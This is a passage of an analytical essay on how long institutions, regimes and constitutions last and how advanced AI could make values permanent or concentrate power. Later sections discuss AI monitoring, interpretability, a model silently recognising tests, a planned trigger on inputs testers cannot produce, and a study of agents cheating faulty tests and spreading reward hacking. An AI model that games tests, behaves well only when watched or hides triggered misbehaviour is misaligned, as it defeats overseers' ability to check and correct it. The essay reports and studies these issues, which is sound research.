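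Sevilla calls the pooling naive, and the pooled estimate is less certain than its small margin of error (0.02) suggests. The method gives more weight to more precise estimates, so two of the five causal estimates receive about 99% of the weight. One is the link between slave exports and distrust, which Sevilla found was no longer significant without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. The other is Sevilla's own new analysis of which Italian cities won medals for resisting fascism. The pooling also ignores whether each effect is positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. I would treat 1% as a rough guess for the kind of event that economists choose to study, and it may well be too high for past events in general.

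### Studying the survivors

Economists tend to write about the past when they can still see traces of it. Voth points out that papers finding no persistence are rare, and gives witch-hunts as an example. There are good reasons to expect places that persecuted more witches to treat women worse today, but he knew of no paper showing this. He suspects that researchers may have looked for the link and not found it.

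Researchers who test enough possible links will also find some by chance. With 20 historical events and 10 modern outcomes, there are 200 pairs to test, and about 10 will look significant at the 5% level even if none is real. Voth suggests that researchers register their hypotheses before looking at the data.

Publishing mainly significant results also exaggerates real effects, because a small study of a small effect reaches significance only when chance makes the effect look large. Sevilla calculates that a study like the one linking slave exports to African incomes would, on average, overstate an effect of the expected size about threefold.

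The problem is worse for anyone estimating how long lock-ins last. Suppose 100 colonial institutions each left a clear mark, and 90 of those marks faded within two centuries. If economists wrote only about the other ten, readers would think such marks almost never fade.

Even a sound estimate may apply only to some places. Bisin and Moro (2020), in *LATE for History*, explain that persistence studies often measure the effect in places that changed course because of the historical event. For example, good institutions might raise income by 10 in half of all colonies and by 2 in the other half. If only the first half adopted them when settlers arrived, the study would correctly find an effect of 10, but the average for all colonies would be 6.

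### Effects that vanish and return

Some effects of the past seem to disappear for a long time and then come back. *Time-varying persistence*, a post on the history and politics blog Broadstreet, collects several cases. In one, Austrian towns that Ottoman armies had pillaged in 1529 and 1683 were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. Voth, who discusses the same research, says this changed in 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkey's possible entry into the European Union. The party then gained most in the pillaged towns.

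In Greece, people living where German soldiers had massacred civilians in the Second World War later bought German cars as readily as people elsewhere did. During the debt crisis, when many Greeks saw Germany as an enemy again, sales of German cars fell further in those places than in the rest of the country.

A Ukrainian case has the most bearing on how regimes last. Stalin's government caused a deadly famine there by seizing grain from peasants. The communities it hit hardest were the most opposed to Moscow early in the Second World War and again around the collapse of the Soviet Union, but between 1946 and 1958 they were less anti-Russian than other places. The researchers argue that repression makes people disloyal, but that they hide it while the government is strong enough to punish them again. If so, people's obedience to a strong regime is poor evidence that they have accepted it.

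Unlike a comparison of two maps, these studies follow the same places over time, so a town's climate or distance from the sea can't by itself explain a sudden change. But the idea of a dormant effect is hard to disprove, since a researcher who finds nothing in one decade can look in another. Sevilla was unconvinced when Voth and his co-author used this idea to explain why medieval pogroms barely predicted anti-Jewish riots in the nineteenth century.

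### How strong a lock-in this supports

The evidence gives little support to the idea that a single colonial institution usually fixes a place's prospects for centuries. The past as a whole could still matter a lot, because small effects add up. Ten independent events that each explained 1.2% of the variance would together explain 12%. Voth reports that countries' incomes in 1500 explain about 20% of the variation in their incomes in 1998, although geography could account for much of that. Like Dell's comparison, these percentages leave out any harm that every place suffered equally.

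For the very long run, whether an effect is still shrinking matters more than its size today. Sevilla found no clear relationship between the size of an effect and the time since the event, but seven papers on different subjects can't settle the question. If one effect halves every 300 years, and another halves over the first 300 years and then stays constant, less than a billionth of the first will remain after 10,000 years, and half of the second. A persistence study done 300 years after the event would find the same result for both.

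## How long regimes, states and constitutions last, and what ends them

Persistence studies usually start from traces of the past that are still visible, so they miss whatever has faded. Political scientists can avoid this by listing every constitution or regime of a given kind, including those that failed within a year, and recording when each began and ended. They can then use those dates to calculate the rate at which such constitutions or regimes end.

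The conversion is simple if the exit rate is constant. When half of a group has ended after *m* years, the chance that any one member ends within *t* years is

1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

A median life of 20 years, for example, means a 29% chance of ending per decade and a 97% chance per century.

### Constitutions

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) lists 792 constitutions, covering every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. A rewrite counts as a replacement only if the country ignored the old constitution's amendment procedure.

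Nobody knows how long the 192 surviving constitutions will last, but leaving them out would make constitutions look more fragile than they are. Survival analysis, a method common in medicine, includes them by counting each as lasting at least as long as it has so far. With this method, Elkins and colleagues estimate that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% remain at 50. At a constant exit rate, a median of 18 years means that 32% end within a decade and 98% within a century.

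Constitutions seem to become somewhat less likely to end as they age. At a constant death rate, only 15% would reach age 50, and between ages 18 and 50 the rate works out at about 26% per decade. The team's later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. But an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives lower yearly death rates, with a peak of 2.7% at age 15 and about 2% at age 50. Those rates are inconsistent with a 19-year median, because even at the peak rate throughout, 59% of constitutions would reach age 19. The true rate is probably between 2% and 4% a year.

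Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. These figures correspond to exit rates of about 7% and 34% per decade. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, though many of the others were adopted too recently to have done so. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's has lasted 200 years largely because it is so easy to change.

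A constitution that survives by changing doesn't lock in much. South Korea has thoroughly revised its constitution through formal amendments, and Chile kept Pinochet's constitution, heavily amended, when it returned to democracy. A form of government can also persist while constitutions are replaced. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844, but Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian.

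Unusually few constitutions appear to have been replaced in 2025. At a rate of 3% a year, about six of the 192 constitutions in force in 2006 would end in a typical year. Several countries tried to replace theirs in 2025, but ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* reports that only Guinea succeeded, under a military regime. That count leaves out suspensions, and a single year is too short to establish a trend.

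### Autocratic regimes

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition Iran has had two regimes since 1925, the Shahs' monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979, although each has had more than one leader.

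The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes, in which officers rule collectively, and personalist regimes, in which one man dominates, lasted a median of 8 years. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

More than half of these breakdowns led to another autocracy. In these data the average leader lasted about 7 years and the median regime 14, but the median unbroken period of autocracy, which would matter most to someone living under a dictatorship, was 28 years. The end of a monarchy was especially unlikely to lead to democracy. Of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended, only Nepal became a democracy, and in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan a long civil war followed.

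*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) uses yearly scores for 193 countries from 1800 to 2018, ranging from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Klimm estimated the chance of moving from each score to every other within a year, then simulated 100,000 countries starting at −10. Half had risen above zero after 69 years. When the simulated countries started at +10 instead, half had fallen below zero after 244 years.

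Klimm's figure of 69 years is much longer than 28 partly because he starts from the most extreme autocracies and his data include the nineteenth century. His figure of 244 years is longer than the period his data cover, so it depends on assuming that a country's past doesn't affect its next change. His method also gives every possible change at least a small probability, so it could not identify a permanent regime even if one existed.

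Autocracies have become more likely to give way to democracy since the Cold War, but personalist regimes, which are the least likely to do so, have become more common. Klimm's model projects that the share of autocracies will rise until 2063, reaching 34% of countries, before settling at 28%. Individual cases are hard to predict. Geddes and colleagues wrote that Syria's government was falling, but it survived until December 2024. They saw Tunisia as the one clear success of the Arab Spring, but its president suspended parliament in 2021.

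### Do states become more fragile with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The study analysed 324 states from the four millennia up to 1800 (Resource, *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023). A second database of 291 political units gave a similar result (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). An earlier analysis of 42 empires had found a constant risk, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at 200.

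If a state's yearly risk of ending were constant, an average life of 200 years would mean a risk of 0.5% a year, or 39% per century. If the risk instead started at zero, rose steadily for 200 years and then stayed level, it would have to level off at about 0.9% a year to give the same average. A state would then have a 20% chance of ending in its first century, 49% in its second if it survived the first, and 59% in each later century it reached. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 150 at the constant rate.

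Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that the dates behind this research reflect rough agreement among experts. The events counted as endings vary widely, from a complete collapse to a coup that brought in a new Chinese dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire. Some of these would have made little difference to a peasant.

The table applies a constant exit rate to each estimate, which overstates the risk for old constitutions and understates it for old states.

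| Arrangement | Starting figure | Chance of ending per decade | Chance of ending per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| National constitution | Median 18 years | 32% | 98% |
| Autocratic regime, all types | Median 14 years | 39% | 99% |
| Military or personalist regime | Median 8 years | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Autocratic monarchy | 2% a year | 18% | 87% |
| Unbroken period of autocracy | Median 28 years | 22% | 92% |
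| Full autocracy, in Klimm's model | Median 69 years | 10% | 63% |
| Full democracy, in Klimm's model | Median 244 years | 3% | 25% |
| Premodern state | Average 200 years | 5% | 39% |

### What lasted in the oldest institutions

Some institutions have survived much longer than these rates would suggest, but usually only part of each has stayed the same. The papacy has kept its name and office for well over 1,500 years. More than 260 men have held that office, cardinals have chosen the pope only since the eleventh century, and the Catholic Church has changed its teaching on religious freedom and lending at interest.

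One family has supplied Japan's emperors for about as long. It survived largely by not ruling, since regents and shoguns held power for most of that time and the 1947 constitution gives the emperor no powers of government. Dynasties that did govern did not last as long. Chinese ones lasted at most around 300 years, according to a summary from Washington State University. Yet China kept returning to rule by an emperor from 221 BC until 1912, so this form of government lasted about seven times as long as the longest-lived ruling families.

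The most durable part of caste has been the rule that people marry within their own group. Many Indian communities have followed it for well over a thousand years, while their occupations and relative status have shifted. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, but most Indians still marry within their caste. There is no ruler to overthrow, and a couple who break the rule alone may lose the support of both families. This resembles technological lock-ins in which nobody gains by switching alone, except that in caste some people also benefit from their rank.

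These famous cases are all survivors, so they are a poor guide to how often institutions end. If 1,000 religious movements each had a 20% chance of ending per century, about 12 would still exist after 2,000 years.

Imperial rule in China is a stronger challenge to the short lifespans in the table. An arrangement tends to last longer the more broadly we define it. A particular emperor reigned for some years, his dynasty lasted a century or two, and rule by emperors lasted two millennia. A bad future might persist in the same way, with rulers and constitutions changing while most people remained powerless. But even rule by emperors ended, and most monarchs who still reign have little power.

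### Causes of breakdown

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four reasons governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion. They argue that past instability is weak evidence about a future without these causes. The list isn't meant to be complete, and the survival data support some of the causes better than others.

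Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions, too, are more likely to end after defeat in war, and also when neighbouring countries adopt new ones.

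Having fewer dangerous neighbours hasn't made empires last much longer. In *Cliopatria*, a database of states and empires since 3400 BC, most large ones lasted only a few centuries, and the largest lasted no longer. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* suggests a reason, based on a simulation of the Old World. Rivals annexed 70% of the simulated states, and the other 30% collapsed from within once there were too few elite positions to go round. All of the largest simulated empires collapsed from within, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. The simulation assumes this kind of elite conflict, so it can't prove that real empires fell that way, but it gives some reason to doubt that a world government would be safe merely because it had no foreign enemies.

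Regimes often survive the death of their leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak succeeded him from the same inner circle and the regime continued. In Geddes and colleagues' data, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, yet the office survived in the West until 476. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

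Succession may affect a regime's values more than its lifespan. Caplan considers it by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, where the party stayed in power but later leaders abandoned much of what Stalin and Mao had stood for. Sandberg's figure is consistent with this, because it measures only time in office. An ageless dictator might change a regime's lifespan very little but still keep its ideology fixed for longer.

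The values of ordinary people also change as generations replace one another, but the survival data barely test this. Elkins and colleagues suggested that constitutions might be vulnerable when a new generation takes over. In their 2007 estimates, the risk of a constitution ending peaks at around ages 10 and 35. Only the second peak might fit a change of generation, and the estimates in their book have a single peak at 15.

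Technological change is just as hard to measure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite farming, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Such changes are too few and too slow to give a yearly rate. Economic crises are easier to date, but Geddes and colleagues warn that a well-known study, which found that crises don't destabilise dictatorships, counted a dictatorship as ending only when democracy followed. It therefore missed any crisis that led to one autocracy replacing another.

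The evidence is strongest for threats from inside the country. In data from Geddes and colleagues, coercion ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes that fell, where coercion includes coups, uprisings, insurgencies and, less directly, foreign invasions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish rebellions that succeed because soldiers or officials desert the ruler from those that succeed even though soldiers and officials stay loyal. Elite splits are usually of the first kind, which loyal AI systems could prevent if they replaced soldiers.

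Their list leaves out two causes, one of which is that rulers sometimes give up power without being forced to. Most military dictatorships that ended did so this way, through elections or rule changes made by insiders. Across all types of dictatorship, nearly three-quarters of uncoerced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five coerced ones. The endings most likely to bring democracy therefore often depended on rulers accepting the loss of power. Better defences wouldn't prevent such an ending, though rulers determined never to allow one could make it much less likely.

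The other explanation is slow internal decay. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may lose resilience as inequality grows, institutions extract more, administration becomes more complex and the environment deteriorates. One possible example is the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. This is suggestive, but Scheffer told *Resource* that there is too little data on most premodern states to test the idea.

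None of these institutions comes close to permanence. Even at the lowest rate in the table, that of full democracies in Klimm's model, a quarter would end within a century. Since precedent doesn't support a permanent lock-in, the case for one has to rest on AI removing almost all the causes that ended earlier arrangements. Suppose five independent causes each bring a 1% risk of ending per year, and AI eliminates four. The fifth would still give the arrangement a 63% chance of ending within a century.

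## How AI could make institutions and values permanent

Most of the causes that ended earlier regimes depended on people. Rulers died, soldiers changed sides, children dropped their parents' beliefs and foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove nearly all of these causes, because AI systems could do every job that a government now needs people to do. They think a government staffed by AI could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years.

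To make its goals permanent, an institution would have to keep an exact record of them, act on that record faithfully, and stop anyone or anything from disrupting it. The argument that AI could make this possible assumes systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence. It concerns what determined people with enough resources could build, and barely addresses whether anyone would.

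### Keeping an exact record of the goals

Until now, people who wanted to bind distant generations have had to rely on writing. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers what they think of gene editing. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead of a text, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. When a new dilemma came up, officials could start the stored mind and ask it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

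The method would work for good goals and bad ones. Founders could use it to keep decisions democratic, ban a class of weapons, or make everyone revere one religion.

Bits in computer memory occasionally flip, but a computer can correct these errors by keeping several copies of every bit and regularly resetting them all to the majority value. Suppose an institution wants to keep a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years. Suppose also that each copy of a bit has a probability *p* = 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on a given day, and that the computer resets the copies once a day. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3*p*². With five copies, at least three have to flip, and since there are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, the probability is about 10*p*³.

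| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit per day | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 97% of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻²² | About 900,000 wrong bits |
| 5 | 10⁻³² | About a 1 in 34,000 chance of even one wrong bit |

Two extra copies cut the expected number of errors by a factor of 30 billion, and known error-correcting codes need less space than full copies. The institution would also have to replace worn-out hardware and keep its copies in several places so that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

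Multiplying *p* by itself is valid only if the copies fail independently. Suppose an event that destroys every copy happens once in a million years on average. The record would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion, no matter how many copies there were. Such an event could be a worldwide war, sabotage, or a flaw in software that every site runs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a global catastrophe or deliberate action could still wipe out the record. They consider this part of their argument solid, and it is solid as a claim about storage.

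### Acting on it faithfully

Someone has to carry out a stored goal for it to have any effect, and AI enforcers could have several advantages over human officials. They needn't want status or fear for their own survival, testers could put them through thousands of simulated crises, and supervisors might be able to read their thoughts.

This assumes that somebody can align AI systems, meaning give them the intended goals. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that this would be easier for a government seeking permanence than for AI companies. Human-level systems would be enough for the government, and if it had no rivals, it could use slow and expensive methods. Its AI systems would also need to share its values only approximately. If each generation of heirs kept 95% of its parents' values, only 8% would be left after 50 generations, so a ruler might well prefer an AI that started with 80% of the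 ruler's values and never changed.

The harder problem is that enforcers have to learn about the world, and learning may change what they want. Human values seem to be a tangle of habits and intuitions that experience can shift, and an AGI's might be similar. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several safeguards:

- Reset most AI systems frequently to a state that testers have already checked.
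- Have systems with less experience supervise those that need long experience, and block anything catastrophic.
- For important decisions, start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders, and let them discuss the question and vote.

Voting reduces errors for the same reason that storing extra copies of a bit does, and both depend on the errors being independent. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all go wrong for the same reason.

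MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one person could end up in conflict. For example, each Stalin might want to be in charge. An AI designed to care about a constitution, and not about its own position, would probably be a safer enforcer.

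Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this step than of the others, but still think it more likely than not that an institution could get rid of practically all the internal drift it wanted to.

### Preventing disruption

The last step makes the strong assumption that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce any number of loyal AI systems. Such an institution would have no ageing rulers, no army that could desert and no foreign enemy. MacAskill adds that advanced AI would foresee most shocks and save leaders from many of their own mistakes.

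Natural disasters would still be a threat. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that they pose a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But large asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly threaten people by darkening the sky and killing crops. AI systems don't need food and could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared, so natural disasters should be much less likely to destroy them than us.

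The population might also rebel. As a safeguard, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning one AI to watch each person at all times. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that probably matched the computing power of a human brain. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and AGI would probably make the world much richer.

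They doubt that an institution would have to go so far. It would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle parts of space it didn't control. It could even let people vote on its policies. Their main uncertainty is about hacking, since one attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one, and extra copies don't prevent that kind of shared failure.

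MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without a single dominant power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. To last, that advantage would have to survive every later invention, and the advantage that castles and trenches gave defenders was only temporary.

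Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that institutions and values could last for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. To last much longer, an institution would have to leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years, and it might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden et al. think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

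### Permanence without an AI government

MacAskill describes other ways for values to become permanent, and some of them don't require a plan to control the future.

One way AI could make values permanent is through the design of new beings. He expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supports him and needs no surveillance. Ordinary people could cause a milder version of this problem. Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and new ones replace them, and moral progress may work similarly. If parents in 1700 had been able to fix their children's moral views, many would have passed on an acceptance of slavery.

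People may also learn to modify their own minds. A believer could choose to become so certain of his religion that no evidence could change his mind, and a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable. Some preferences would be self-reinforcing, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep wishing to do so. This would matter in the long run mainly if the people who did it also held power for a very long time.

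Invention may also run out. Once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, no new technology can upset the existing order as the printing press did. Nobody knows how far away that point is, but even a gradual slowdown would remove some of the pressure for change.

The first division of space could have the most lasting effect. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them. Finders keepers would favour the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill calculates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so settlement could begin soon after an AI-driven boom in technology. Such a division would be a lock-in, but not necessarily a bad one, because with many different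 owners, some might use their share well.

### Checking what a stored mind wants

The founders could store a perfect copy of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, without knowing what goals the model has. If they are wrong about its goals, error correction won't fix the mistake, because it only keeps the stored weights unchanged.

Researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, used to focus on explaining their mechanisms completely. It now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more practical problems, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.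 Models are also becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe another's internal state in words, and a second to rebuild that state from the description alone. The method revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. This matters for lock-in because an AI that recognises tests could behave well only during them. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Lindsey's team uses such tools in its monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

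Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman noted that an AI could plan to misbehave only when it receives an input that testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Testing could not expose that plan, so supervisors would have to find it by looking inside the model, or keep monitoring the model whenever it received unfamiliar inputs.

Two teams' priorities in 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about what AGI could achieve over decades. Thousands of AGI systems could work on interpretability, and a government could choose a design because it was easy to inspect, even if it was slow. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones. The state of the field is stronger evidence against a quick lock-in, because a group that took power soon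 after AGI arrived might have to entrust its goals to an AI that nobody could properly check.

If a regime failed to align its AI, the world wouldn't necessarily become free again. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people never solve alignment but keep building more capable AI, misaligned systems will probably end up in charge. Those systems would also need to verify that their successors would stay loyal. An early failure of alignment might therefore lead to AI rule without making any values permanent.

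### Drift that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can change when it works with other agents, even if its weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

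Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting cheats didn't reliably stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

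AI enforcers would probably share a record of past decisions, as judges do. If one of them departed from the constitution and nobody reversed the decision, others might treat it as a precedent. The results also suggest a weakness in one of the safeguards from *AGI and Lock-in*. If copies of the original mind discuss a case before voting, one can pass a mistake to the others, and their votes are then no longer independent. It would be safer to have them vote before discussing the case.

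Other results from the same study support the argument for lock-in. Vaid found that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Resetting the agent between problems also helped. When agents went straight on to a second problem, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first one cheated, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them.

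Many of the agents also seem to have taken the accepted cheat as permission to cheat, in which case their goals may not have changed. The experiments show that an agent's conduct can change even when its weights don't, but they lasted only a few rounds, so they can't show whether a carefully supervised institution would drift over centuries.

### Goals that stop making sense

A goal can also fail because the world no longer fits the words or concepts that define the goal. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote to each person, and people then learn to copy themselves. The founders never considered whether someone who makes a million copies the day before an election gets a million votes. Their stored mind can't answer until it has learned about copying, and learning about it makes it a slightly different mind from the one they stored.

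*AGI and Lock-in* suggests some ways to tell whether a copy has learned something or been corrupted. An informed copy's wishes might plainly contradict what the founders said. A less informed copy might hear a fair summary of those wishes and conclude that the informed copy had broken a rule that the less informed one never wanted broken. The verdict might also depend on the order in which the copies heard the arguments. If these signs didn't settle the matter, a cautious institution could choose a safe compromise and keep its AI systems away from the troublesome idea in future.

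In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and then all technological change. Even an incoherent set of values might last if nobody could examine it. But a society that stopped inventing too early might never be able to leave Earth.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also concede that all institutions that keep thinking about ethics might eventually reach much the same conclusions, for example if there are moral truths to discover. In that case, an institution could keep a mistaken view only by refusing to think about it. This is somewhat reassuring about open-minded societies, but much less so about dictators, who have often banned ideas.

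### Competition

The economist Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill is too quick to infer permanent values from immortal AI. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is also immortal, but it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality doesn't bring control of the world, because immortal beings can compete with each other. Hanson thinks MacAskill's account works only if one AI rapidly becomes far more capable than everyone else, a scenario known as "foom" that he considers unlikely.

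*AGI and Lock-in*, published the following year, partly answers Hanson. Its case for lock-in relies on constant checking against a stored original as well as on immortality. Firms change as they hire new people and chase new customers, and software often fails because the systems around it change. An institution that controlled its surroundings would face less of this pressure. But this reply assumes that the institution has no serious rivals, so Hanson's doubts about a takeover are harder to answer than his doubts about stable values. MacAskill replies that AI progress may become so fast that even a small lead becomes decisive.

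Overcoming Bias adds that any power on Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" isn't really at issue. That may be true, but Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives covers a billion years, so a tyranny that lasted until the aliens came would have ruled nearly all of those lives.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, reaches a similar view in *Weak point in “most important century”*, where he names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his own argument. He thinks technology could remove ageing, the turnover of generations, natural shocks and much of the chaos that limits governments today, but competition between societies might persist because advanced societies could still attack one another. That competition might end if one country gained a huge lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy,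 or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

Continued competition wouldn't necessarily keep the future open, though. Karnofsky describes a world in which the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings gradually replace all the others. If beings who care only about expansion started as 1% of the population, and their numbers grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, they would make up 99.5% of it after 1,000 years. This would greatly narrow what the future could contain, even though nobody chose or enforced it. If these beings had lives of little value, the result could be a non-extinction lock-in.

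Avoiding both outcomes may require deliberate safeguards, which carry their own risks. MacAskill's book calls this the "lock-in paradox": we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. He would like humanity to spend centuries debating how to live before doing anything irreversible. Hanson answers that an authority strong enough to guarantee such a debate, or to limit competition between nations, could itself freeze values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. Neither can cite a precedent on that scale, because no one has ever governed the whole world.

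### Would anyone choose it?

Karnofsky stresses that a government that could lock in its society might not do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree, and acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. People who are unsure of their values have good reason to leave room to change them. Several groups would also have to agree on what to make permanent, which *AGI and Lock-in* describes as a much bigger obstacle than the cost.

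But people also have strong motives to choose some degree of permanence. MacAskill lists attempts by rulers to stamp out rival beliefs, from Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, to Stalin's purges. Rulers who no longer aged would also have a selfish reason to keep power. Well-meaning people may want permanence too, since anyone who fears a fascist takeover has a reason to make one impossible, just as a fascist has a reason to rule out democracy.

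AGI could add to the temptation by packing many years' worth of inventions and power struggles into one. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, people might need much more stable institutions to stay safe for the rest of their own lives. Once the surveillance and loyal AI systems were in place, a further thousand years of stability might take few extra resources. Wealth would also help, since a rich society could afford this stability and still give everyone a comfortable life.

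Even if AI makes permanent lock-in feasible, a *bad* lock-in could still be unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that permanent lock-in is feasible. If it is, there is a 20% chance that some group gains the power it requires, and if one does, a 25% chance that it locks in bad values and never relents. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 3%. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything in *AGI and Lock-in* and still consider a permanent tyranny improbable.

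Karnofsky argues that even a small yearly risk of lock-in adds up, because an open society can become locked in at any time and can't then become open again. People who saw the danger could try to reduce that risk, but to keep it near zero indefinitely they would need safeguards that lasted as long as the regimes they were meant to prevent.

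## How AI could concentrate political power

A group that wanted to make its values permanent would first have to gain and keep power. Until now, that has required soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. Because these people can refuse, rulers have had to offer them something in return. If AI can do the work instead, most people lose that leverage, possibly without anyone planning it.

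### Why rulers have needed people

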